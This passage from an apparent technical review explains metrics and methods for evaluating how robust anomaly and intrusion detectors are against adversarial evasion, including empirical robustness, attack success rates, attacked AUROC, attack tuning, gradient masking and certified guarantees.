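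If the evaluator treats E's smallest perturbation as infinite, both means over all five samples become infinite, but the medians stay at 3 and 0.6. The results also depend on the norm. Filtered ER is 0.21 with L1, 0.30 with L2 and 0.38 with L∞, and ordinary ER is 0.39 with L1 and 0.51 with L∞.

An untargeted attack would distort ER further if the detector had more than two classes. If the attack on E changed the detector's answer from "leak" to "blockage", the alarm would still sound, but the toolbox's formula would count the attack as a success and ER would rise to 0.48.

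Filtered ER is the best of these figures for judging evasion, but it isn't quite the average harmful evasion distance. It leaves out D, although a longer search might have found a perturbation of D that evades the detector and still does harm. With D and E both missing, the 0.30 covers only the three samples that were easiest to attack.

### What the measure offers

Computing ER requires only the original samples, the altered samples and the detector's outputs for both. It works for neural networks, decision trees and hand-written rules, and for a commercial product whose internals the evaluator can't see. The toolbox's loss sensitivity metric averages the size of the model's gradients, so it can't be used on a detector that has none. The attack that produces the altered samples may need gradients, but the evaluator can replace it with one that doesn't.

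Perales Gómez and colleagues chose ER because it is independent of the model. It also gives them a single number to consider alongside ordinary detection performance. They recommend the detector with the highest robustness, provided that its detection performance is not much worse than that of the alternatives. A single number is convenient for this, but it does not show how many samples it is based on.

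### When a value of zero means that no attack succeeded

If every attack fails, m is 0 and the formula for ER becomes zero divided by zero, so software has to substitute a value. Holistic AI's code returns 0.0 whenever no prediction has changed. *Metrics*, the guide to Holistic AI's open-source library for assessing AI systems, notes that 0 indicates that the predictions were the same before and after the attack, but it also says that a higher value means a more robust model. On that scale, a detector that resisted every attack gets the worst possible score.

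Suppose an engineer improves the detector in the five-sample example until only D gets through. ER rises from 0.45 to 0.9. If the engineer then stops D too, ER falls to 0.

The convention is even more awkward with filtered ER, where the set can be empty even though the attack evaded the detector every time. The pressure reading from earlier starts at 5 and is harmful above 3. A detector with its threshold at 4 lets through a reading of 4, which is truly adversarial and has a relative size of 1/5, or 0.2. A perfect detector with its threshold at 3 lets through only a harmless reading of 3. Its ordinary ER is 2/5, or 0.4, but its filtered ER has no values to average. An evaluator who records the missing value as 0 will rank the perfect detector below the one with its threshold at 4.

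A reader can recognise an exact 0 in raw output as a failed attack, because a deterministic detector can't change its answer unless the input changes, so a successful attack always has a relative size above 0. Further processing can hide the failure. If three attacks on a detector give 0.5, 0.4 and 0, their mean is 0.3, and a reader who sees only the mean can't tell that the third attack failed. Rounding can also make a success look like a failure, because a relative perturbation of 0.002 becomes 0.00 when rounded to two decimal places.

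Replacing the 0 with infinity would be right only if no successful perturbation existed, and a failed attack doesn't prove that. According to the documentation for raitap, another robustness-testing tool, such an outcome "just means the configured attack failed". It seems best to leave the value undefined and report the number of attempts, the attack and the budget, for example "no successes in 500 attempts with perturbations up to 12".

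### What current tools and recent papers use

Tools differ in which samples they average over. The toolbox and Holistic AI both average relative size over the samples whose predictions changed, and Holistic AI uses the L2 norm by default. HEART, a library built on the toolbox, reports the mean perturbation over every attacked sample, including failures, without dividing by the size of the original. It also reports the model's accuracy with and without the attack. *Robustness metrics*, the documentation of a package for testing image classifiers, lists the average L0 and L2 sizes over successes only, along with the numbers of successes and failures, which would let a reader see when there were no successes to average.

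None of these general-purpose measures includes a harm check, so an evaluator who wants filtered ER has to remove the neutralised samples first. With Holistic AI's function, this takes one extra line of code because the function accepts any list of samples and predictions. Rauber and colleagues' software accepts custom definitions of an adversarial sample, so an evaluator with an automatic harm check could build it into the search.

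*Benchmark Evaluation of Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Sen, Glomb and colleagues, 2023) tests intrusion detectors for smart grids, which are electricity networks with digital monitoring and control. It defines a sample's robustness as the smallest L2 perturbation that changes the detector's answer, without dividing by the sample's size. A change in either direction counts, so the definition covers false alarms on normal traffic as well as evasion.

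Several papers from 2026 fix the size of the change and measure how often the detector fails, rather than averaging perturbation sizes. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) combines the attack success rate with two measures of classification quality in one index for network intrusion detectors. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) sets perturbation budgets in advance and computes how well the detector classifies each of 12 attack types. *ARTA* (2026), which studies time-series detectors, adds random noise at rates from 1% to 20% and tracks how far detection quality falls.

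## Measuring how often the detector fails under attack

An evaluator can also fix the perturbation budget in advance and measure the fraction of samples that get past the detector. Failed attacks still count in this fraction, so the evaluator isn't left with nothing to average. But papers differ in which samples they attack and what total they divide by, and either choice can change the result greatly.

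### The attack success rate

The attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of samples attacked. In the earlier five-sample example, the rate is 80% if success only requires evading the detector and 60% if the altered sample also has to be harmful. Some papers call it the "fooling ratio" or "evasion rate", as *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) points out.

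An attack's success rate depends on the denominator as well as on the definition of success. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) divides by the samples that the model classified correctly before the attack, whereas Hossain and Moriano (2026), in *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS*, divide by all the altered samples, including those the detector already misclassified. Hossain and Moriano tested five detectors on messages from a car's internal network, changing each data byte by at most 5 on a scale from 0 to 255. In recordings of an attack on the reversing lights, a decision tree missed 43% of the unaltered malicious messages. The reported success rate of a single-step gradient attack was 44%, so that attack seems to have had almost no effect. A stronger attack with many small steps reached 95%.

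*Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World* (2024) omits the measure because it can't distinguish a powerful attack from a detector that was already weak. Dividing only by the samples that the detector caught before the attack removes much of this problem, but then each detector is scored on a different set of samples. Suppose there are 100 harmful samples. Detector A catches 90 of them, and the attacker gets 45 of those through, a success rate of 50%. Detector B catches only the 50 most obvious ones, and the attacker gets 15 of those through, a success rate of 30%. Under attack, A still catches 45 samples and B catches 35, even though the success rates make B look more robust.

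The detection rate under attack avoids this mistake because it divides by all the harmful samples. If the attacker leaves alone the samples that the detector already misses, then

detection rate under attack = ordinary detection rate × (1 − attack success rate)

which gives 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% for A and 0.5 × 0.7 = 35% for B.

Another solution is to attack the same samples for every detector. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, compared nine versions of a Windows malware detector using only the files that all nine caught. This is fair, but the weakest version largely determines which files remain. At the strictest setting, only 54 files were left for September 2024, a month with 1,337 malware samples in the dataset. Those 54 are the most obvious malware, so attacks on more typical files might succeed more often. Li and colleagues sensibly also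 report the ordinary detection rate on all the malware.

### Detection at a fixed false-alarm rate

Because a lower threshold makes any detector harder to evade, a fair comparison gives every detector the same false-alarm rate. The evaluator does this by setting each threshold on unaltered normal data. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, give a simple rule for n normal samples that played no part in training. To allow a false-alarm rate of α, sort their scores from lowest to highest and use the k-th score as the threshold, where

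k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 999 normal samples and a limit of 1%, k is 990, so nine of the samples score above the threshold. A limit of 0.5% requires at least 199 normal samples, because k exceeds n with any fewer. The rule also assumes that future normal data will resemble the samples used to set the threshold.

The chosen false-alarm rate can substantially change the measured attack success rate. Li and colleagues set thresholds for false-alarm rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%, and the same attack succeeded against one of their defences on average 40%, 27% and 18% of the time, respectively. The lower thresholds may not explain the whole difference, because the set of files that all nine versions caught also changed.

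In this measure, the attacker alters only the harmful samples. Hossain and Moriano also altered normal messages to cause false alarms, and they report the two success rates separately. In one set of recordings, the same kind of attack got 93% of malicious messages past a random forest, a detector made of many decision trees, but made it flag only 0.5% of normal ones. Because normal messages are far more common, the combined success rate would be under 5%, which would hide how many malicious messages got past the detector.

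### Why accuracy misleads

Accuracy, the share of all samples that the detector classifies correctly, has the same weakness. In one set of Hossain and Moriano's recordings, 88 of the 58,020 messages are malicious and carry false engine temperatures. Before any adversarial alteration, their neural network missed all 88, yet its accuracy was 99.8%.

Accuracy also changes little under an evasion attack. Suppose a test set has 9,900 normal samples and 100 attacks, and a detector catches 90 of the attacks and raises 99 false alarms.

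| | Attacks caught | Normal samples passed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before evasion | 90 of 100 | 9,801 of 9,900 | 98.9% |
| After complete evasion | 0 of 100 | 9,801 of 9,900 | 98.0% |
| A detector that never raises an alarm | 0 of 100 | 9,900 of 9,900 | 99.0% |

The attacker has defeated the detector completely, but accuracy has fallen by less than one percentage point. The useless detector in the last row has the highest accuracy of the three. Dividing the drop by the original accuracy doesn't help, because the result, which *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* calls attack deterioration, is still only 0.9%.

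### AUROC and PR-AUC on attacked data

The AUROC, which measures how reliably anomalies score above normal samples, requires no threshold, and the ratio of anomalies to normal samples doesn't affect it. To measure robustness, an evaluator computes it after an attack. If a is an anomaly, b is a normal sample, s is the anomaly score and ε is the budget, the version in which the attacker alters only anomalies is

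robust AUROC = probability that the lowest s(a + δ) with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε is higher than s(b)

Papers also use versions in which the attacker alters only the normal samples, or both the normal samples and the anomalies. Suppose a detector scores three anomalies at 5, 8 and 11 and three normal samples at 1, 3 and 4, and an attacker can shift any score by 3 within the budget.

| What the attacker alters | Anomaly scores | Normal scores | Pairs in the right order | AUROC |
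|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5, 8, 11 | 1, 3, 4 | 9 of 9 | 100% |
| Anomalies | 2, 5, 8 | 1, 3, 4 | 7 of 9 | 78% |
| Normal samples | 5, 8, 11 | 4, 6, 7 | 7 of 9 | 78% |
| Both | 2, 5, 8 | 4, 6, 7 | 4 of 9 | 44% |

The version with altered anomalies is the right one for evasion, because an intruder usually can't alter everyone else's normal traffic. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) uses the equivalent for unfamiliar images. In *RODEO*, Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2025) consider attacks in both directions, a harsher test. *ARAE* (2020) alters only the normal samples. When the attack budget rose from 0.05 to 0.1, an older detector's AUROC fell from 0.56 to 0.17 and the new detector's fell from 0.86 to 0.76. This is good evidence that the new detector resists attacks that cause false alarms, but it doesn't measure evasion.

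AUROC often falls below 0.5 under attack. In *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection* (2021), an undefended autoencoder's average AUROC on handwritten digits fell from 0.964 to 0.051, which means it put nearly every pair of normal and anomalous examples in the wrong order. On ordinary data, reversing the score would fix this, but an attacker who knew about the reversal would push the scores the other way.

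The attack may miss the most damaging perturbation, so the AUROC measured under attack is an upper bound on the true worst case. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023) distinguishes this "adversarial AUC" from a "guaranteed AUC", a lower bound based on a proven limit on how far the score can move. *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching* (2025) derives such a limit for its own detector. If the network's output changes by at most L times the size of a change to its input, a perturbation of size ε can change the anomaly score by at most (L + 1)ε. With L = 1 and ε = 0.5, an anomaly that scores more than 1 above the threshold is guaranteed to stay flagged. Like the proof for the digit classifier, this guarantee covers perturbations that change the true class.

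AUROC weights all false-alarm rates equally, including those no operator would accept. PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, puts more weight on whether alarms are correct. Precision is the share of alarms that are real attacks, and recall is the detection rate. In the accuracy example, the detector raises 90 correct alarms and 99 false ones, so its precision is 48%. If evasion cuts the correct alarms to 30, precision falls to 23%. *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection* (Yao, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 36 methods, reports AUROC to measure ranking quality and PR-AUC because anomalies are rare.

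PR-AUC depends on how rare the anomalies are. Random guessing gives a PR-AUC of roughly the share of anomalies, 1% in this example, whereas its AUROC is always 50%. Leaving neutralised samples in with the label "anomaly" unfairly lowers both PR-AUC and AUROC, because the detector is right to give them low scores. But removing them makes anomalies rarer, which lowers precision even though the detector is no worse. If the evaluator removes half of the 100 attacks and the detector still catches 30% of the rest, precision drops from 23% to 13% (15 correct alarms out of 114). The evaluator therefore needs to give the remaining attacks extra weight to restore their original share.

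### How detection falls as the budget grows

All of these measures depend on the budget, and a detector that does well at one budget may fail at another. Li and colleagues trained one version of their malware detector to resist perturbations of up to 2/255 of the feature range. At that budget, attacks succeeded 2–5% of the time. At 8/255, they succeeded 70% of the time with the false-alarm rate at 2%. A version trained for the larger budget reduced the attack success rate to 9% but caught less unaltered malware.

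*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert and Göpfert, 2019) therefore proposed plotting performance against the budget instead of picking a single budget. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) calls such a curve the main tool that should drive robustness evaluations. Plotting the curve takes little extra work if the attack looks for the smallest successful perturbation. In the five-sample example, the successful perturbations had sizes 1, 2, 3 and 9, so the detection rate falls from 100% to 80% at a budget of 1, to 60% at 2, to 40% at 3 and to 20% at 9. An attack that uses its whole budget has to run again for each budget, although Carlini and colleagues suggest using a binary search for each sample to save time.

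Here are two invented detectors with the same false-alarm rate:

| Budget | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate of A | 95% | 90% | 60% | 20% | 5% |
| Detection rate of B | 85% | 80% | 70% | 55% | 40% |

A is better up to a budget of about 1.5 and B is better beyond that, so an evaluator who tested only at 1 would choose A even though B is better at 3. The ranking of real detectors can also change with the size of the attack. In *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (2020), one detector of adversarial images overtakes another as the perturbations grow.

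Several measures reduce the curve to one number. The simplest is the area under the curve, which gives an average detection rate when divided by the largest budget. A variant called ARA counts only the area above the detection rate that random guessing would achieve. For an anomaly detector with a 1% false-alarm rate, that baseline should also be 1%, since flagging 1% of samples at random would catch 1% of the attacks.

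Another measure, from a tool called ROBY, is the share of the budget range over which performance stays acceptable. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* combines the two ideas in a measure called EVP, the area under the curve up to the point where performance first falls below an acceptable minimum. Joining the points in the table with straight lines gives these results:

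| Summary of the curve | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Average detection rate, budgets 0 to 2 | 84% | 79% |
| Average detection rate, budgets 0 to 4 | 55% | 67% |
| Share of budgets 0 to 4 with at least 80% detection | 33% | 25% |
| Share of budgets 0 to 4 with at least 50% detection | 56% | 83% |
| EVP with a minimum of 80% | 1.21 | 0.83 |
| EVP with a minimum of 50% | 1.81 | 2.38 |

Each summary can favour either detector, depending on the largest budget or the minimum that the evaluator chooses. The EVP paper found the same with image classifiers. An ordinary model ranked first when the minimum accuracy was above about 95%, but as the minimum fell, first place went to models trained against progressively larger perturbations. The operator should choose the minimum before anyone sees the curves, based on how much harm a missed attack would do.

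When a curve counts only truly adversarial samples, the success rate can fall as the attack budget grows. This couldn't happen with a perfect search, because every smaller perturbation would still be available. But many attacks push the score as low as the budget allows. In the earlier pressure example, where readings above 3 are harmful and the alarm sounds above 4, an attacker starting from 5 with a budget of 1 reaches 4 and succeeds. With a budget of 3, the same attack continues to 2, which is no longer harmful. A falling success rate is therefore probably a sign of overshooting rather than greater robustness.

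### Joint success rates

A joint success rate counts a sample only if it meets every condition at once. Carlini and colleagues describe the requirement for malware: the altered program has to evade detection and still behave as malware. Some papers report the two rates separately, which isn't enough to work out how many samples do both. Suppose 60 of 100 altered samples evade the detector and 60 are still harmful. All of the following are possible:

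| Overlap | Evade and harmful | Evade only | Harmful only | Neither | Joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As large as possible | 60 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 60% |
| As if unrelated | 36 | 24 | 24 | 16 | 36% |
| As small as possible | 20 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 20% |

In general, if the two rates are p and q, the joint rate is at most the smaller of them and at least p + q − 1 (or zero, if that is negative). Multiplying the two rates here gives 36%, but this assumes that evading the detector and staying harmful are independent. The true figure is probably often lower, since making a sample look normal can remove the harm.

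More conditions widen the range. If 80% of the samples also meet a limit on how often the attacker may query the detector, the joint rate could be anywhere from 0% to 60%. The attack might therefore never meet all three conditions at once, even though each separate rate looks respectable.

Multiplying the two rates is correct if the second rate applies only to the evading samples. If 60% of samples evade and 60% of those are still harmful, the joint rate is exactly 36%. Papers don't always make clear whether the second rate covers all samples or only the evading ones. The same altered sample also has to meet all the conditions. If one attack makes a program evade the detector but breaks it, and another keeps it working but fails to hide it, neither attack has succeeded.

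### When to count and when to measure size

A count is the better choice when the attacker's limits are known. If a water utility knows that an intruder can reach only four sensors, it will want to know what share of attacks using four sensors would evade the detector, which it can't learn from an average perturbation size. A count is also better when many attacks fail, since ER leaves out the failures.

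Perturbation size is more useful when nobody can justify a particular budget, or when the goal is to measure a detector's margin. It is also usually reported for attacks with no budget limit, since these should eventually succeed on every sample. But if only truly adversarial samples count, even an unlimited attack can fail, so the joint success rate is worth reporting too.

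## Making the attack strong enough to trust the figure

Success rates and perturbation sizes both depend on the attack used to measure them, and an attack can only show that some perturbation is enough to evade the detector. If an attack succeeds with a perturbation of size 3, the smallest evading perturbation is at most 3, but it could be 0.5. A weak attack makes a detector look more robust than it is, because it succeeds too rarely or changes samples more than a competent intruder would.

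A weak attack can also make empirical robustness (ER) too low, because ER leaves out failed attacks. In the earlier five-sample example, ER was 0.45, but a weaker attack that succeeded only on the easiest sample would give 0.1. Improving the attack may therefore raise ER even though the detector hasn't changed.

### Choosing the attack's settings

Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators to assume that the attacker knows how the whole detector works, apart from secrets that are easy to replace, such as freshly drawn random numbers. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so a well-run white-box attack gives the tightest upper bound. The whole detector includes any step that rescales the readings or averages the score over time. If the evaluator attacks only the neural network, the other steps may undo the perturbation.

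The attack should target the class "normal", because an untargeted attack may use up its steps moving a sample from one anomaly type to another.

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony et al., 2024) distinguishes two families of attack. A fixed-budget attack maximizes damage within a given perturbation budget, which suits reporting a success rate. A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest perturbation that works, which suits reporting an average perturbation size. Evaluators who measure perturbation size with a fixed-budget attack need to choose the step size and stopping point carefully.

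In the earlier pressure example, the reading starts at 5, the alarm sounds above 4, and the pressure is harmful above 3, so the true evasion distance is 1.

| Step size | Stops at first evasion? | Steps taken | Final reading | Measured size | Still harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Yes | 10 | 4.0 | 1.0 | Yes |
| 0.3 | Yes | 4 | 3.8 | 1.2 | Yes |
| 0.7 | Yes | 2 | 3.6 | 1.4 | Yes |
| 2.0 | Yes | 1 | 3.0 | 2.0 | No |
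| 0.1 | No | 30 | 2.0 | 3.0 | No |

A step of 0.7 inflates the measured perturbation size by 40%, and a step of 2 doubles it. Without a stopping rule, even the smallest step triples it. The attack with a step of 2 and the one without a stopping rule also make the sample harmless, so they miss the dangerous reading of 4. Overshooting gets worse with more features, because a signed step moves all of them. With 100 features, one step of 0.1 in each has an L2 size of 1.

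A little extra computation can remove most of the overshoot. With a step of 0.7, the detector flags the reading of 4.3 and passes the next one, 3.6. The midpoint, 3.95, also evades detection, so testing it cuts the measured size from 1.4 to 1.05. Cinà and colleagues ran a similar search over budgets to turn fixed-budget attacks into minimum-norm ones, and one of them, APGD, then did about as well as the best attacks built to find the minimum norm. The attack can also start with large steps and shrink them. None of the top attacks in Cinà and colleagues' tests used a fixed step size.

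An attack that takes small steps needs many iterations. With a step of 0.1 and a limit of five steps, the attack on the pressure reading stops at 4.5 and counts as a failure. The number of steps times the step size should at least equal the budget, and usually has to exceed it because the attack rarely moves in a straight line. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps and checking that the attack's success rate doesn't rise. On images, white-box attacks generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, although one case took a million, and attacks without gradients often need over 100,000 queries. A low limit saves the evaluator time but doesn't reflect a real constraint on the attacker, since almost anyone who can compute 100 steps can compute 1,000.

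Restarting the attack from random points around the original sample helps when a single run moves in the wrong direction. For instance, an attack that starts at 5 and follows the score downhill never reaches the earlier detector's blind spot between 9 and 10. Carlini and colleagues report that random starts can reduce the perturbation by 10%, and that using at least 10 starts works well. The evaluator should keep the smallest successful perturbation from all the starts, measured from the original sample rather than from the random starting point.

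The attack should also stop separately for each sample. Suppose three samples need 2, 5 and 20 steps to evade, but the software stops only when the whole batch has evaded. If all three keep moving in the same direction, the average perturbation rises from 9 steps' worth to 20. According to Cinà and colleagues, many implementations have a related flaw in that they return the last sample they tried, which isn't necessarily the best. If a harm check is available, the best sample is the least perturbed one that both evades and passes the check, so the search may have to continue beyond the first evasion.

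No single attack is best on every sample, so it's worth running several and counting a sample as evaded if any of them succeeds. If one attack gets 40 of 100 samples past the detector and another gets 35, with 15 in common, the success rate is 60%, compared with 40% for the better attack alone.

### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

Even well-chosen settings don't help if the gradient is useless. Suppose the detector rounds the pressure to the nearest 0.5 before computing its score. A tiny change to the reading then usually leaves the score unchanged, so the gradient is zero and the attack never changes the reading. The evaluator records a success rate of 0%, although a reading of 4 still evades the detector. Researchers call this gradient masking. It often happens by accident in anomaly detection, because a decision tree's score is constant almost everywhere and jumps at its splits.

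An adaptive attack is one designed for a specific detector. If the detector rounds its inputs, the evaluator can use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which computes the gradient as though the rounding weren't there, and then test the altered samples on the real detector. If the detector adds random noise or random shifts, the evaluator can average the gradient over many draws. For decision trees, the evaluator can use an attack that needs only the detector's outputs, or attack a similar neural network and test the resulting samples on the trees. Carlini and colleagues consider tests without adaptive attacks to be of very limited use.

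They also list several cheap checks, which apply when every evading sample counts as a success:

| Warning sign | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| A single-step attack beats one with many steps | The longer attack has a bug or a poor step size |
| A larger budget gives fewer successes | The attack is flawed |
| An attack without gradients, or random search, succeeds where the gradient attack fails | Gradient masking |
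| Samples made on a similar model succeed more often than a white-box attack | Gradient masking |
| The attack fails even with the detector's randomness fixed or its defence removed | The attack doesn't work |

Failing any of these checks is good evidence that the robustness figure is too high, though passing them all doesn't prove that the attack is strong. Such overestimates have been common. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), an overview of robustness testing, describes how a standard set of four attacks lowered the measured accuracy of all but one of more than 50 defended models, often by over 10 percentage points. More recently, image models that clean their inputs with a diffusion model lost their apparent robustness once evaluators computed the gradients correctly and took enough random samples.

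### One detector under three attacks

*Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (Khan and Krawczyk, 2025) shows how much the choice of attack can matter for an anomaly detector. The paper's detector looks for defects in photographs of manufactured products and needs only a few photographs of normal ones. It divides each photograph into small patches, describes each patch using the large pretrained image model DINOv2, and measures the distance to the most similar patch in the normal photographs. The anomaly score is the average of the largest 1% of these distances.

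The most similar patch can change abruptly when the image changes, which makes the gradient too noisy for an ordinary attack. Khan and Krawczyk therefore trained a small neural network to predict the distances and attacked that network instead. With four normal pictures per product, their attack cut the undefended detector's AUROC on the MVTec-AD dataset from 97.5% to 25.8%.

They then added a defence that shifts the image by a few random pixels several times, takes the median result, and uses another small network to clean up the patch descriptions. These are the defended detector's results on the same dataset, with each pixel changing by at most 8/255 of its range:

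| Attack | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 97.7% |
| One gradient step (FGSM) | 78.2% |
| 20 gradient steps (PGD) | 76.2% |
| Adaptive: averages over random shifts and includes the defence | 67.1% |

An evaluator who ran only the single-step attack would report a loss of 19.5 points, but the real loss is at least 30.6. The defence still helps considerably, and the stronger attacks caused larger losses than the single-step attack, as expected.

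But 67.1% is probably not the worst case either. The adaptive attack needs more tuning, because on another dataset, VisA, it was slightly weaker than ordinary PGD, leaving an AUROC of 62.5% rather than 61.8%. All three attacks use gradients, so they can't rule out gradient masking as convincingly as a gradient-free attack could. The network that supplies the gradients learned from normal images only, so it may be a poor guide to hiding defects. The attacks also alter both normal and defective images, so the figures don't measure evasion alone.

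### How AttackBench ranks attacks

Two implementations of the same attack can give very different results. Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine image classifiers. They allowed each attack 2,000 queries per image, counting requests for either the model's output or its gradient. They scored each implementation by how close it came to the best result any implementation achieved.

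The score uses the curve of accuracy against budget. For each image, the benchmark takes the smallest successful perturbation found by any attack, and these give the curve of an ideal combined attack. If ρ is the model's accuracy without an attack and ε₀ is the budget at which the combined attack reduces accuracy to zero, then

optimality = (ρ·ε₀ − area under this attack's curve) / (ρ·ε₀ − area under the combined attack's curve)

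Both areas cover budgets from 0 to ε₀. Suppose a model classifies four images correctly and the smallest known perturbations are 1, 2, 3 and 4. Then ρ is 1, ε₀ is 4 and the combined attack's area is the average, 2.5. Another attack needs perturbations of 1, 3, 4 and 8. Its last result counts as 4 because the area stops at ε₀, so its area is 3 and its optimality is (4 − 3) / (4 − 2.5), or 67%. The final ranking averages this score over several models.

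Only a few attacks came close to 100%, and none reached it, which is another reason to combine several. A later summary, *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), lists σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and APGD as consistently good. But a good attack can perform poorly in a particular library's version. With the L1 norm, the original version of APGD scored 90.9% on small photographs, while the version in IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox scored 26%. The toolbox used five random starts by default instead of one, and the extra starts used up the queries before the attack could try smaller budgets. With more queries, the gap might be much smaller.

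This matters for ER because the toolbox that defines it also supplies attacks for computing it. DeepFool, the attack used for the original relative measure, was among the worst with the L2 norm. It scored 41% in one library and 32% in the toolbox, so its perturbations are often further from the smallest possible than its design suggests. The benchmark also uncovered five programming errors, some of which made attacks crash.

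AttackBench covers only image classifiers and gradient-based attacks, so its ranking may not hold for sensor readings or network traffic. Its method would still apply to them. An evaluator can run several attacks on the same detector, find the smallest perturbation that succeeds on each sample, and measure how close each attack comes to it. A score of 100% would only mean that no other attack in the set did better.

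### Estimating a lower bound with CLEVER

To find out how much smaller the true minimum could be, the evaluator needs a lower bound, a size below which no perturbation can succeed. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proposed a score called CLEVER that estimates such a bound without running an attack.

The idea is that a score can't fall far over a short distance unless it is steep. Let g(x) be the margin by which the model prefers its current class to the class "normal", or, for a detector with a single score, the anomaly score minus the threshold. If the slope of g never exceeds L within a distance R of the sample, then

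smallest evading perturbation ≥ min(g(x) / L, R)

If the score is 3 above the threshold and the slope is never more than 1.5, the attacker has to move the sample by at least 2. The limit R is needed because the score might be steeper further out. The slope is the gradient's L2 norm for L2 perturbations and its L1 norm for L∞ perturbations.

L is called a Lipschitz constant, and nobody can compute it exactly for a large network. CLEVER estimates it by computing the gradient at random points within R of the sample. Weng and colleagues used 500 batches of 1,024 points and kept the steepest slope from each batch. The true maximum is probably a little higher than any slope they measured, so they fitted a reverse Weibull distribution, which describes maxima that have an upper limit, and used that limit as L.

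If the random points miss a steep region, L is too low and the score is too high. In the example, an estimated slope of 1 instead of 1.5 would give a "lower bound" of 3, but an attack might succeed at 2.5. Weng and colleagues found such contradictions themselves. For the photograph classifier Inception-v3, the L2 score exceeded the size of a real adversarial perturbation for 15% to 25% of images, depending on the target class. For two other classifiers, the share was 4% or less.

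Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". He considered a model that rounds its inputs, so its score changes in steps. The random points that CLEVER samples almost always land on the flat part of a step, so CLEVER's estimate makes the model look extremely robust. Replacing each vertical edge with a very narrow ramp makes the function continuous, as CLEVER's theory requires, but the random points still miss the ramps.

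Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that an evaluator with white-box access can use BPDA to estimate gradients through the rounding. When they tested this, rounding a classifier's inputs did not raise its CLEVER score. This answers the objection only if the evaluator knows where the masking is, and CLEVER doesn't reveal masking that nobody has noticed.

CLEVER also needs a model with usable gradients, so it works for ordinary neural networks, including those that are not differentiable everywhere, but not for decision trees. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* caps the score at R, so a score of exactly R may mean only that the calculation reached the cap. The toolbox's untargeted version takes the lowest score over all other classes, so an evaluator studying evasion should use the targeted version with "normal" as the target class.

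### Detectors with a guarantee

Some detectors have a guaranteed lower bound on how far an input must move before the answer changes, usually because their designers built them to allow one. A common method, randomized smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of the input and combines the answers, which *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) does by majority vote. If the noise has standard deviation σ and at least a share p of noisy copies would give the majority answer, the answer can't change within a distance of σ·Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, that distance is 0.64. The detector estimates p from a limited number of copies, so the guarantee holds with a stated confidence, here 99.9%.

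More noise gives a larger guaranteed distance but can hide the anomaly, as *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* (2024) points out. Its detector has a guaranteed AUROC of 98.2% on one set of images, but only for perturbations of L2 norm up to 0.2. *Fortifying Time Series* (2026) smooths the anomaly score of time-series detectors and states its guarantee in dynamic time warping distance, which allows for stretches and delays in time.

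All these guarantees stop at some perturbation size, so they are of little use against malware, where nobody looks at the file and an attacker can add as much padding as they like. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) limits the kind of change instead of its size. Without the source code, an attacker can easily add sections or imported functions to a Windows program, but can't easily remove the ones the program needs. A monotone detector uses only features that such changes can't lower, and its score never falls when a feature rises, so no amount of padding can bring the score back below the threshold. The guarantee covers any malware that the detector flags before it is modified.

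The drawback is a large loss of accuracy. Gimenez and colleagues chose 40 suitable features by hand and compared ordinary models with monotone ones. They ran eight black-box attacks on 200 detected malware files for each model.

| Model | AUROC | Malware that resisted every attack |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 89.9% | 100% |
| Monotone neural network | 69.0% | 100% |
| Boosted decision trees | 92.3% | 99.0% |
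| Monotone boosted decision trees | 76.2% | 100% |

The ordinary neural network also resisted every attack and was much more accurate. But its 100% means only that eight attacks failed, each limited to 60 seconds, while the monotone network's 100% is proven. Whether the proof is worth losing 21 points of AUROC depends on how determined the attackers are. They also have less reason to attack a detector that already misses more malware.

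The guarantee also depends on the features. With EMBER, a standard set of several thousand malware features, the monotone network resisted only 71.5% of the attacks on detected files, while the ordinary network resisted 82.0%. Some EMBER features are proportions, which an attacker can lower by adding something else. When Gimenez and colleagues kept only the features that a collection of known attacks never lowered, monotone trees reached an AUROC of 86.7% and resisted every attack, but a new kind of change could still break them. Their other method, ERDALT, learns suitable combinations of features from known attacks. It reached an AUROC of 93.0% and resisted 96.0% of attacks, but it has no guarantee against unfamiliar changes.

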